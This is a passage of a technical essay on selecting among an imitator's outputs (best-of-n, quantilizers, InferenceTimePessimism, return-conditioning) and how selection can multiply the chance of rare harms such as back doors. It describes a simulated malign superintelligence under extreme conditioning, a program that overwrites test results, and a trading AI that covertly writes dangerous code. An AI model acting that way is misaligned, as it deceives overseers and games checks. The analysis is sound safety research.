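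The effect of limiting the number of draws depends on what happens when the draws run out. Suppose again that p is 0.01 and the limit is 50. If the company delivers nothing when all 50 draws fail, up to 100 in a million of the programs it does deliver could have back doors, as with unlimited retries. At most about 40 in a million requests could result in a program with a back door, because most requests end with no program.

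If the company instead hands over a failed program when all 50 fail, this is best-of-50 with a pass-or-fail score. Passing programs become 39.5 times as likely, and 60% of deliveries are failures. With a limit of 500 draws, they become 99.3 times as likely, and fewer than 1% of deliveries are failures. Further draws make little difference because the ratio can't exceed 1/p. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes more generally that ties limit how far best-of-n can shift a distribution. For other target distributions with ratios of at most M, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the error from stopping after N draws shrinks exponentially with N/M.

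It also analyses what happens when M is set below the target's largest density ratio. The method then lowers every ratio above M to M and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This can remove most of the danger from a badly chosen target. For example, the distribution from the previous section has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and puts back doors in 38% of programs, making each back-doored program 380,000 times as likely as under P. With M = 100, only about one in 6,200 of the programs that rejection sampling accepts would have a back door.

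## Calculations: how rare superhuman results are in human behaviour

A company that selects the best 1% of its imitator's programs multiplies the risk of harm by at most 100. The cap is 1/p, where p is the fraction of programs selected, so it is higher if the company wants programs better than any human writes, because it then has to select for something humans almost never produce.

### If quality follows a bell curve

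Suppose program quality is normally distributed under P. The best of a billion independent attempts would typically be about six standard deviations above the mean, so six is a reasonable estimate of the limit of human performance. The table gives the probability that a single program is at least K standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence from P of the distribution conditioned on this event.

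| K | Probability under P | KL of conditioning (nats) | K²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 10.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.01 billion | 20.7 | 18 |

K²/2 approximates the KL divergence from conditioning, and it is the exact KL divergence from shifting the whole bell curve up by K standard deviations. Shifting gives a smaller divergence because it leaves half of the programs below the line. However, it puts no cap on the density ratio. If the curve shifts up by six standard deviations, a program eight standard deviations above the old mean becomes about ten trillion times as likely, compared with a billion times under conditioning.

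No method can raise average quality by K standard deviations for less than K²/2 nats. Equivalently, a KL budget of D nats buys an average improvement of at most √(2D) standard deviations. Mroueh proves this for any sub-Gaussian score, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. To see why, measure quality r in standard deviations from its mean under P. For any positive number λ, a standard inequality gives

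λ × (average of r under Q) ≤ D + ln(average of e^(λr) under P).

The last term equals λ²/2 for a normal distribution and is at most λ²/2 under the sub-Gaussian condition. Dividing by λ shows that the average is at most D/λ + λ/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2D), where it equals √(2D).

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.62 nats, so it can raise average quality by at most 2.7 standard deviations. The actual gain for a normal distribution is 2.5. Ten nats, roughly what OpenAI reported for reinforcement learning on summarisation, could raise it by at most 4.5. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit, because it depends only on the tails of the score under the base model.

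Doubling the gain takes four times as much divergence, but the worst-case probability of harm grows much faster. Conditioning at three standard deviations makes harmful outputs at most 741 times as likely, and at six, up to a billion times as likely.

### Forty decisions in a row

Many hard tasks require a long run of good decisions. Suppose a program involves 40 design decisions, and a programmer makes each one well enough with probability one half, independently of the others. All 40 turn out right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Each decision adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the improbability of the result, for a total of 27.7 nats. Probably nobody has ever written the whole program, even though a programmer makes each of its decisions half the time.

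This result depends heavily on the chance of success at each step. If each decision has a 70% chance of being right, one program in 1.6 million gets everything right, and at 90% one in 68 does. The result also depends on the decisions being independent. If one programmer in 1,000 is an expert who gets each decision right 95% of the time, at least one program in 7,800 succeeds, and nearly all the successes come from experts.

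The normal approximation is inaccurate for such extreme results. The number of good decisions out of 40 is roughly normally distributed, and getting all 40 right is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. The normal formula gives this a probability of one in 8 billion, which is about 140 times too high.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) provides figures from a real task, chess, using a model trained to imitate amateur players rated up to 1000. The model's games against a chess engine lasted about 38 moves on average. When it sampled moves according to its predicted probabilities, 56% of them were among the engine's top five choices. If moves were independent, the model would play only such moves throughout a 38-move game about once in 3 billion games.

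A company that can check each decision before making the next needs only about 80 draws, instead of a trillion, to get 40 good decisions. If the decisions are independent, the finished program follows the same distribution either way, so checking each decision saves computing power but doesn't reduce the possible increase in harm.

### Where the harm bound gives out

If the base rate of a back door is one in a million, the δ/p bound becomes vacuous at 4.75 standard deviations, where p falls to δ. The threshold would rise to 6.0 standard deviations if the programmer were a thousand times more trustworthy, and to 7.0 if a million times. In the 40-decision example, the bound is vacuous at all three base rates.

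The worst harms should have lower base rates than back doors. The takeover that Cohen and Hutter discuss has never happened, though roughly 100 billion people have lived. When an event has not occurred in N independent trials, a common 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/N, which here is 3 in 100 billion. Using this limit as δ gives a bound of 3% at six standard deviations.

The limit could be too high or too low. It counts lives, and a life includes far more behaviour than a single output, so the rate per output could be far lower. But hardly any of those people were able to take control, so the rate could be higher for an AI system that had the chance.

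### A rare source that always passes

So far, every program that passes has come from a human at their best. Now suppose that one sample in a million comes from another source and always passes. A trillion samples would then include about 990 human programs at least six standard deviations above the mean and a million programs from the other source, or about 1,000 for each of those human programs.

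In general, if the other source supplies a share ε of the samples and passes with probability s, and human programs pass with probability p, then its share of the selected programs is

εs/(εs + (1 − ε)p).

The table gives this share for a source that always passes.

| Standard the program must meet | ε = 1 in a million | ε = 1 in a billion | ε = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 3% | 0.003% | 0.000003% |
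| 5 | 78% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 44% |

As the threshold rises from four to five standard deviations, the one-in-a-million source jumps from a small share of what the company receives to most of it. Even with a pass rate of only 1%, it would outnumber exceptional humans ten to one at six standard deviations.

The danger depends on the source. If it is a cheat, such as a program that overwrites the test results, the company gets about 1,000 cheating programs for every good one. If it is faulty scoring, such as a test server that occasionally records a pass at random, nearly all the selected programs are ordinary human work, with back doors at about the usual rate of one in a million. In that case the company keeps its safety guarantee but doesn't get superhuman software.

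With language models, the other source could be the model's prediction of what an AI would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with chess in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. They argue that a good predictor of text would make the same inference. If it were conditioned on a full solution to AI alignment appearing within a year, it might produce its best guess at what a malign superintelligence would write to manipulate the reader.

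Their threshold for this is the ε of the mixture calculation, which here is the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any observation. Conditioning on anything less probable than ε should, in expectation, produce the superintelligence's output. Because ε is the model's estimate, it can be above zero even if no such AI has ever written anything.

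This worry applies to models that predict a world with AI in it. A perfect copy of human programmers would give us no AI-written programs to select. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data so that the model learns never to predict any. They doubt that this would be enough, because some AI text might slip through and a superintelligence could manipulate humans into writing what it wanted.

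They also suggest asking for less. A developer could work through a list of increasingly improbable conditions, measure how well the model performs under each, and stop when performance stops improving. The mixture calculation suggests a similar check on the pass rate. If a one-in-a-million source always passes, the pass rate levels off at one in a million, however high the company sets the standard. A pass rate that levels off is a sign that programs are passing for some reason other than skill.

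### Jermyn's argument about power and safety

Jermyn made a version of this argument in 2022, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a score. Jermyn's version prompts a language model to write as a good person describing how they would accomplish a task, then draws many samples and returns the best.

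With a single sample, the system is as safe as a random good person, and no more powerful. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both kinds of output are rare in the base distribution. With more samples, the model might imitate an excellent biologist on the best day of their life, or a biologist more capable than any likely to exist. With even more samples, it might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a good human biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

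Jermyn also doubts that the method is competitive, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of selection. Reaching six standard deviations takes about a billion samples, which is 30 bits of selection (20.7 nats). Using the computing power to train a bigger model for longer might work better.

In the comments, readers objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of optimiser, not to make generative models safer. They also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than flaws in the training distribution. That expectation seems right for mild selection. With selection at four standard deviations, a one-in-a-million flaw accounts for only 3% of the output. But selection at six makes the same flaw, otherwise negligible, account for nearly all of it.

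Another objection was that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits may not exist. This affects guarantees about average harm. The bound on the probability of harm holds however bad the harm is, but it offers little reassurance if the harm is catastrophic and the probability isn't tiny.

### Heavier tails

Human performance may not follow a normal distribution. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In most samples, a power law fit individual performance better than a normal distribution, which predicted far fewer exceptional performers than there were. But the study looked at people, and the quality of individual programs could be distributed differently.

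The next table compares the normal distribution with two heavier-tailed ones, an exponential distribution and a power law. The chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ under the exponential distribution and 1/x³, for x above 1, under the power law.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 34 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 122 |
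| 6 | 1 in 1.01 billion | 1 in 1,097 | 1 in 300 |

With a power law, one attempt in 300 reaches six standard deviations, so conditioning on such a result makes harm at most 300 times as likely. But a result that common is not superhuman. If "superhuman" means better than the best of N earlier human attempts, a new attempt from the same distribution has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being superhuman, whatever the distribution's shape, as long as there are no ties. After a billion attempts, the chance of beating the record is about one in a billion, or 20.7 nats.

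Under the power law, requiring twice the record quality adds only 2.1 nats of KL divergence, whereas going from six standard deviations to twelve under the normal distribution adds 55. Heavy tails also loosen the √(2D) bound. For a class of moderately heavier tails that includes the exponential, Mroueh's bound gains a term proportional to D, so a large KL divergence may allow much more improvement than it would under a normal distribution.

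Errors in the score can have heavy tails too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty while its true quality barely improves. Under further conditions, the same happens when a developer conditions on a high score. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, selection can raise true quality without limit.

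### Errors that average out

An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators without any selection by outcome. If people make different mistakes, their most common answer may be better than what any one of them would usually give. Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" for a model outperforming every demonstrator it learned from. They prove that a perfect imitator can't do this by sampling outputs in their natural proportions if all the demonstrators face the same inputs and contribute equally, because its average score then equals the demonstrators' average. It may succeed at a low sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards its most likely outputs and so works like a majority vote.

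Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess, training each model only on players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The stronger players' moves were less varied, and the researchers suggest that their mistakes therefore cancelled out less. The improvement was uneven, with large gains in a few positions and small ones elsewhere. The researchers emphasise that voting removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

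Lowering the temperature also raised the share of the first model's moves that were among the engine's five best from 56% to 67%. If moves were independent, a 38-move game with only such moves would occur once in 4.4 million games instead of once in 3 billion.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger effect under ideal conditions. They invented a set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing. At temperature zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, compared with about 20% at ordinary temperature. On 40 independent questions, that improvement would raise the chance of a perfect score from about one in 10²⁸ to better than one in 7,600. Real people, as Abreu and colleagues note,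 often share misconceptions, which voting can't remove.

Voting and outcome selection affect rare harms very differently. Voting makes common choices more common and rare ones rarer, so it nearly eliminates any back door that requires an unusual choice. But if most programmers make the same mistake, voting causes the imitator to make it almost every time.

Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to outdo its demonstrators. It can learn each subject mainly from the people who know it best, because experts write more about their own subjects, as lawyers do about law. It can also combine facts that no single expert knew all of. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) suggests that a model might also find patterns in human records that people missed, such as cycles in astronomical observations. The paper found little evidence of superhuman performance at the time.

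None of these routes requires selecting rare outputs, so the δ/p bound doesn't limit them. They also weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator will be unable to do what humans can't. A model with the combined knowledge of many specialists may do things that none of its demonstrators could.

### Speed, numbers and reinforcement learning

Imitators can also be superhuman by working faster. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), superhuman performance from imitation typically comes from performing human actions faster and more reliably. If an imitator takes a minute to write an ordinary program that would take a person a week, no one has selected among its outputs, so the back-door rate stays at one in a million.

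Generating many outputs is still risky. To find one program six standard deviations above the mean, the company has to generate and test about a billion, of which around 1,000 will have back doors. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar warning about running many predictions in parallel. If each run has an independent one-in-a-million chance of imitating a deceptive AI, the first such imitation should be expected after about a million runs. The runs may not be independent, though. If the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to such AIs existing, then either all the runs are dangerous or none are, and extra runs add little risk.

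Recent superhuman results show little about what imitation can achieve alone. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and AlphaZero later surpassed the leading engines through reinforcement learning, while Zhang and colleagues' imitators played like ordinary amateurs. Leading language models add reinforcement learning to imitation, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to a given result.

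The √(2D) bound also applies to these models. If quality is normally distributed under the base model, training that raises average quality by ten standard deviations must move the model at least 50 nats from the base model.

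## Proofs: selecting by an imperfect score

A score usually leaves something out. A company that ranks programs by speed may select fast programs that leak data. The earlier bounds on harm still hold, because they depend on how far selection moves the distribution, not on what the score measures. But they cover only the probability of a harmful event. The company will also want to know how much damage to expect, and whether the selected programs are really better than unselected ones.

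### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer over programs ranks everything the imitator might write by score, keeps the top programs that together account for a fraction q of the probability under P, and samples from them in their original proportions. A program that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability above it. Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation, and as q approaches 0 the quantilizer approaches an optimizer that can choose only among programs the demonstrators might write.

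Apart from the program at the cut-off, this is the same as conditioning on the top fraction q, so no density ratio exceeds 1/q. Now suppose each program x has a hidden cost c(x), zero or more, that the score ignores. Then

average of c under Q = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q)c(x) = (average of c under P)/q.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's results, illustrates the bound with q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, for which the expected cost is at most 10 and 100 times that of the base distribution. The company can use the bound without knowing what the hidden cost is, as long as it believes that the cost is low on average when people do the work. The δ/p bound is the special case in which a harmful program has a cost of 1 and any other program has a cost of 0.

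For example, suppose the score is a program's apparent value to the company, which is normally distributed with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. One program in a million has a back door, which does $50 million of damage, so the hidden cost averages $50 per program. With q = 0.01, the average score rises to $15,330 and the average hidden cost is at most $5,000. The company is therefore guaranteed an average of at least $10,330 per program, only slightly more than the $9,950 it would get from plain imitation.

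| q | Average score | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $50 | $9,950 |
| 0.5 | $11,600 | $100 | $11,500 |
| 0.1 | $13,510 | $500 | $13,010 |
| 0.01 | $15,330 | $5,000 | $10,330 |
| 0.001 | $16,730 | $50,000 | −$33,270 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the one before, but multiplies the possible cost by ten. The guarantee is highest when q is about 6%. The true value could be much higher, because if back doors are no more common among high-scoring programs than elsewhere, the hidden cost stays at $50 however small q is.

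Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any selection rule that never multiplies the average hidden cost by more than 1/q, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. Such a rule can't make any program more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P, because the whole cost might fall on that one program. The quantilizer scores highest under this cap for the same reason that conditioning on the top 1% got the highest win rate. In the example, best-of-100 has the same cap, but its average score is about $300 lower than the 0.01-quantilizer's.

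An AI that settles for good enough might still build a maximizer to do the job, since maximizing is an effective way to reach a target. MIRI answers that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. By the same cap, if people would hand a task to a dangerous maximizer once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10 million.

### When the score also leaves out benefits

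Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the score omits can only make things worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption and treats true performance as the score plus an omitted part, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the omitted part averages at least −k under P. So a teacher may forget to include something in the score, but has to get it roughly right when demonstrating the task.

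If the omitted part can never exceed some limit c, a quantilizer still has a guarantee. Its average performance is at least its average score minus

(k + (1 − q)c)/q.

In the worst case, every program outside the top fraction q has the full hidden benefit c. These benefits offset hidden harm in the top programs, so the average over all programs stays at −k. Selection keeps only the top programs, so the benefits no longer offset their harm.

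Even a small hidden benefit can weaken the guarantee a lot. Suppose each program may have up to $100 of hidden value, perhaps because clear comments make it cheaper to maintain. With k = $50 and q = 0.01, the possible loss rises from $5,000 to $14,900, and the guaranteed value falls from $10,330 to $430.

Carey shows that when the omitted part has only an upper limit, the strategy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer for some value of q. Any strategy that might do something the demonstrators never do has no guarantee. Carey notes that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. If actions vary continuously, like steering angles, each exact action has probability zero under P, so a method that settles on a single action could do unlimited harm.

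If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee instead comes from pure optimization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. Suppose the best possible program scores $22,000 and no program can lose more than $4,000 in ways the score misses. Optimizing then guarantees $18,000, the 0.01-quantilizer $11,330 and imitation $9,950. If the largest hidden loss is $20,000, optimizing guarantees only $2,000 and the quantilizer could lose money, while imitation still guarantees $9,950.

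If hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy, even picking the better of two samples, makes some program A less likely than under P and some program B more likely. Suppose A has a hidden benefit and B a hidden harm, sized so that their expected values cancel out under P. Under the new strategy the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, and by scaling up both we can make the expected loss as large as we like.

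This last case seems the most realistic for an AI that acts freely in the world, since ordinary actions can have huge and unpredictable consequences, good and bad. MIRI lists such situations among those in which quantilizers do poorly. An upper limit on hidden benefits is more plausible for a narrow task, where the score and the demonstrations together cover everything important. Without that limit, the company loses its guarantee about average performance but keeps the cap on the probability of harm. Results can still be good without the guarantee. In Carey's experiments, a quantilizer did best on a task where the theorems gave no guarantee.

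### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes a 2021 objection by a user called itaibn0, who claims that a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 this is 6.6 bits, enough to choose among 100 options. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and mostly found this unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 considers quantilizers a failure too.

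The argument has to show that the quantilizer and the optimizer can each match the other's score. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that n bits can describe has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, so a quantilizer with q of about 2⁻ⁿ must return something at least as good. Conversely, a computer can generate a long list of pseudo-random samples from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score, so writing down the position of the first one takes about n bits. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can therefore name a strategy that the quantilizer might have picked, or a better one.

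This equivalence holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Each bit doubles the cap on the density ratio, so 20 extra bits would turn a quantilizer with q = 0.01 into one with q of about one in 100 million. The equivalence also covers only the score. An optimizer might use its few bits for a short description of a program that no human would write, and a quantilizer over human programs would almost never return that program. If the optimizer can only choose from a list of n samples from the imitator, it is doing best-of-n, and the density ratio has the usual cap of n.

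The objection is more serious when selection is extreme. At 30 bits of selection, or one program in a billion, the quantilizer's bound on a one-in-a-million harm is already vacuous, so a quantilizer offers little more protection than a 30-bit optimizer.

### Ordinary steps in an extraordinary plan

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes m independent steps separately, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach 1/qᵐ.

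For instance, suppose an agent plays two games, and its score in each is a number it picks between 0 and 1. People pick their numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes over pairs of moves with q = 1/8 picks a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks two numbers above 0.875, which people do one time in 64. If a hidden harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the average harm is 8 times as high for the first agent as for people, and 64 times as high for the second.

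Taylor gives a more alarming example with a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin flip, so neither choice is ever unusual. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. The AI could therefore write the code of a dangerous AI without making a single unusual trade. The whole sequence has a probability of one in 2^1,000,000 under the base distribution, so a quantilizer over whole sequences would almost certainly avoid it at any practical q.

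Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the original guarantee, but long successful plans are so rare that q has to be tiny. Vanessa Kosoy's work from 2018 on "quantilal control", which LessWrong also lists, offers a way out for some problems. Kosoy considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states and assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, each of which depends only on the state the agent is in. The cap can then apply to how often the agent visits each state, instead of to its whole history. The agent maximizes

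average reward − η × (largest ratio of its visits to the reference policy's visits, over all states),

where visits in the near future count for more and η is the highest average penalty that the reference policy might incur.

The 40 design decisions from earlier show how much this can help. A programmer gets each decision right half the time, so an agent that gets them all right follows that path 1.1 trillion times as often as P does. But if a state records only which decision the agent has reached and whether it chose well, the agent visits each good state twice as often as the programmer does. Any penalty attached to individual states therefore at most doubles. Kosoy also shows that the best policy never needs to remember past states and can be computed in polynomial time. However, that policy may have to act randomly where an ordinary optimal policy would not.

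Kosoy's method doesn't solve the stock-trading example, in which no single trade does harm. The designers could include the full record of trades in the state, but every history would then be a separate state, and the cap would be as strict as before. They would also have to know that the record mattered. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, and Kosoy left unknown environments to later work.

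### How much an inaccurate score costs

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes a flawed score by its estimation error instead of a hidden cost. It assumes that true quality lies on a fixed scale, here from 0 to 1, and that the score estimates it with average squared error ε² under P. A method's regret is how far its average true quality falls below that of some better policy. The paper's question is how small the regret can be for a given error.

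The answer depends on how well the base distribution P covers the better policy. The paper measures this coverage by C, the ratio of the better policy's density to P's, averaged over the better policy's outputs. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the better policy from P. If the better policy is P conditioned on an event of probability p, then C is 1/p.

Selecting harder exposes the company to more of the score's errors. For any distribution Q with coverage C, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

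average error under Q ≤ √(C × ε²).

Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of programs and 0.1 too high for the other 1%, so ε is 0.01. If those overrated programs fill the top 1% of the ranking, conditioning on the top 1% gives an average error of 0.1, ten times ε. This matches the bound, since C is 100.

No method can avoid this problem entirely. For any selection method and any achievable C of 16 or more, the paper proves that there is a case in which the regret is at least

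¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case regret is at least 0.025. With the same ε and C = 10,000, it is at least 0.25, a quarter of the scale. More computing power doesn't lower these bounds, because the score lacks the information needed to do better.

Best-of-n falls short of this limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper bounds its regret by

C/n + √(n × ε²).

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good, but the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain something whose score is far too high. Suppose one program in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-100 returns such a program 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always does.

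The best n is therefore roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C × ε²)^(1/3). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best n would be around 460 and the regret around 0.22, compared with 0.1 for a method that achieves √(C × ε²). Best-of-n also benefits less from more accurate scores, since making ε a thousand times smaller cuts the optimal regret a thousandfold but cuts that of best-of-n only a hundredfold. The paper proves that in some cases best-of-n cannot improve on this slower rate. The company may also be unable to tell when n is too large, because the best value can differ from prompt to prompt.

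If the better policy's largest density ratio is capped, best-of-n does nearly as well as any method can, with that cap in place of C. For a target such as "the top 1% by true quality", the largest ratio and C are both 100, so best-of-n loses little when n is well chosen. It can lose more when the policy makes a few outputs far more likely and most outputs only slightly more likely, because the largest ratio is then much larger than C.

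The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, maximizes the score minus a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence. The target distribution has the density ratio

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

Here β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 99% of programs score 0.5 and 1% score 1. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.405, so the top programs become 5.95 times as likely and the rest 0.95 times as likely. With β = 0.01, the top programs become 50.5 times as likely. Under best-of-n, by contrast, that multiple approaches 100 as n grows.

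The algorithm draws one batch of samples to estimate λ and then uses rejection sampling on another. Drawing more samples makes it follow the target more accurately but doesn't change the target, so its regret never exceeds a fixed bound, however much computing power the company uses. Again ignoring constants, that bound is √(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β. Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches the lower bound. In practice the company won't know C or ε exactly, so it will have to tune β. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm's accuracy stayed roughly steady as the number of samples increased, while best-of-n's accuracy eventually fell.

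A β chosen cautiously to protect average quality can still make rare harms more common. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the recommended β is about 0.001, which allows density ratios up to about 1,000. A back door with a base rate of one in a million could then appear in as many as one program in 1,000.

### A kinder verdict on best-of-n

Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-n looks bad in this theory partly because of how the theory measures success. Multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error without changing which output best-of-n picks. So they measure a score's error by how often it puts two random outputs from P in the wrong order, counting ties as half, and measure performance by win rate.

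They also measure coverage differently. For any number M, they take the part of the better policy's probability that lies above M times P and add it up over all outputs. This total is zero if no density ratio exceeds M. If e is the rate of wrongly ordered pairs, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

n × e + (the part of the better policy above n times P),

up to constants and logarithms. They prove a matching lower bound for every method that works by sampling and scoring, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

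The two results are consistent because a badly overrated output can only lose its comparison, however harmful it is, so its effect on the win rate is limited. In the back-door example, the extra back doors under best-of-100 lower the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but they raise the expected damage from $50 to as much as $5,000 per program. Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot whose worst answer is unhelpful, but it barely reflects harms that are rare and severe.

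Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, since the term n × e keeps growing. They propose a method that penalises density ratios only where they exceed M, and they prove that its ideal form is P conditioned on the top 1/M of scores. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, derived differently. To approximate it, the company draws N programs and picks one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. With M = 100, it would pick from the top 100 of 10,000 samples or the top 10,000 of a million, and the cap on the density ratio would stay near 100 in both cases.

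This version has regret of at most about M × e, plus 1/N, plus the part of the better policy above M times P, so extra samples can't make the guarantee worse. For win rates, Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best possible β, can do worse than their method by an arbitrarily large factor. They expect best-of-n to remain more popular where extra samples aren't a concern, because their method also needs tuning. The quantilizer's cap doesn't grow with the computing budget, which is a good reason for a company worried about rare harms to prefer it.

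### Catastrophic Goodhart

All the regret bounds above assume that scores have an upper limit. Without one, limiting KL divergence may not control even the score itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

To prove the earlier result that heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score without improving quality, the paper constructs a policy that makes extreme errors slightly more likely. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to one in 100 gains at least 10 points of average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that uses errors above a million needs them only once in 100,000 outputs to gain the same 10 points, and its divergence is about 0.0003 nats.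 Still larger errors can make the divergence arbitrarily small. For a normally distributed score, a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows an improvement of at most 0.02 standard deviations.

Almost all outputs of such a policy are ordinary, so their true quality is too. A limit on KL divergence can't rule this policy out, but a cap on the density ratio can, because the policy makes errors above 1,000 ten million times as likely. A chi-squared limit also works in this example, since the error has a finite variance (0.75). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 could raise the average error by at most 0.09.

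A cap on the density ratio prevents such runaway scores but doesn't ensure that selection finds good work. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the company conditions on a score above 10. The error alone exceeds 10 about once in 1,000 outputs, while quality alone does so about once in 10²³. Nearly every output that passes therefore does so because of its error, and as the threshold rises, average quality falls back to what it was without selection. Selection may still make harm up to 1/p times as likely, even when it barely improves quality.

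The paper's positive result for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of quality, which the paper says will probably fail in practice. The results for heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit don't need this assumption, but they show only that bad policies with high scores and low KL exist. Training may well find a different policy.

The researchers tested two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. Using the best example in 1% of outputs would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. Conditioning would raise it far more for the same divergence. These results are reassuring for the two models tested, but light-tailed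 scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and later reward models may behave differently. A developer can avoid the problem by using a score with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail test.

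## Proofs: asking for a high return when luck plays a part

The bounds so far assume that the company selects among finished outputs, and that an output's result depends on the output alone. When an agent acts in the world, its results also depend on luck. A trader can make a bad bet and win, and a programmer can work carefully and still fail because a server goes down. A model trained on successful episodes learns to copy the actions in them but can't reproduce the luck, so the bound on harm can fail.

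### How return-conditioning works

Return-conditioning means asking a model for a high total reward, or return, as users of decision transformers do. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced these models. Each recorded episode is written as a series of triples: the return still to come, the agent's state, and the action it took. The model has the same architecture as a language model and learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To use the model, someone sets a target return. After each action, the environment gives a reward, which the software subtracts from the target before the model picks its next action.

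The paper's opening illustration is the task of finding the shortest path through a network, where each step subtracts one point from the return. The training data contain only random walks. When asked for the highest possible return from each point, the model produces shortest paths, even though nobody demonstrated one on purpose. According to the abstract, the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

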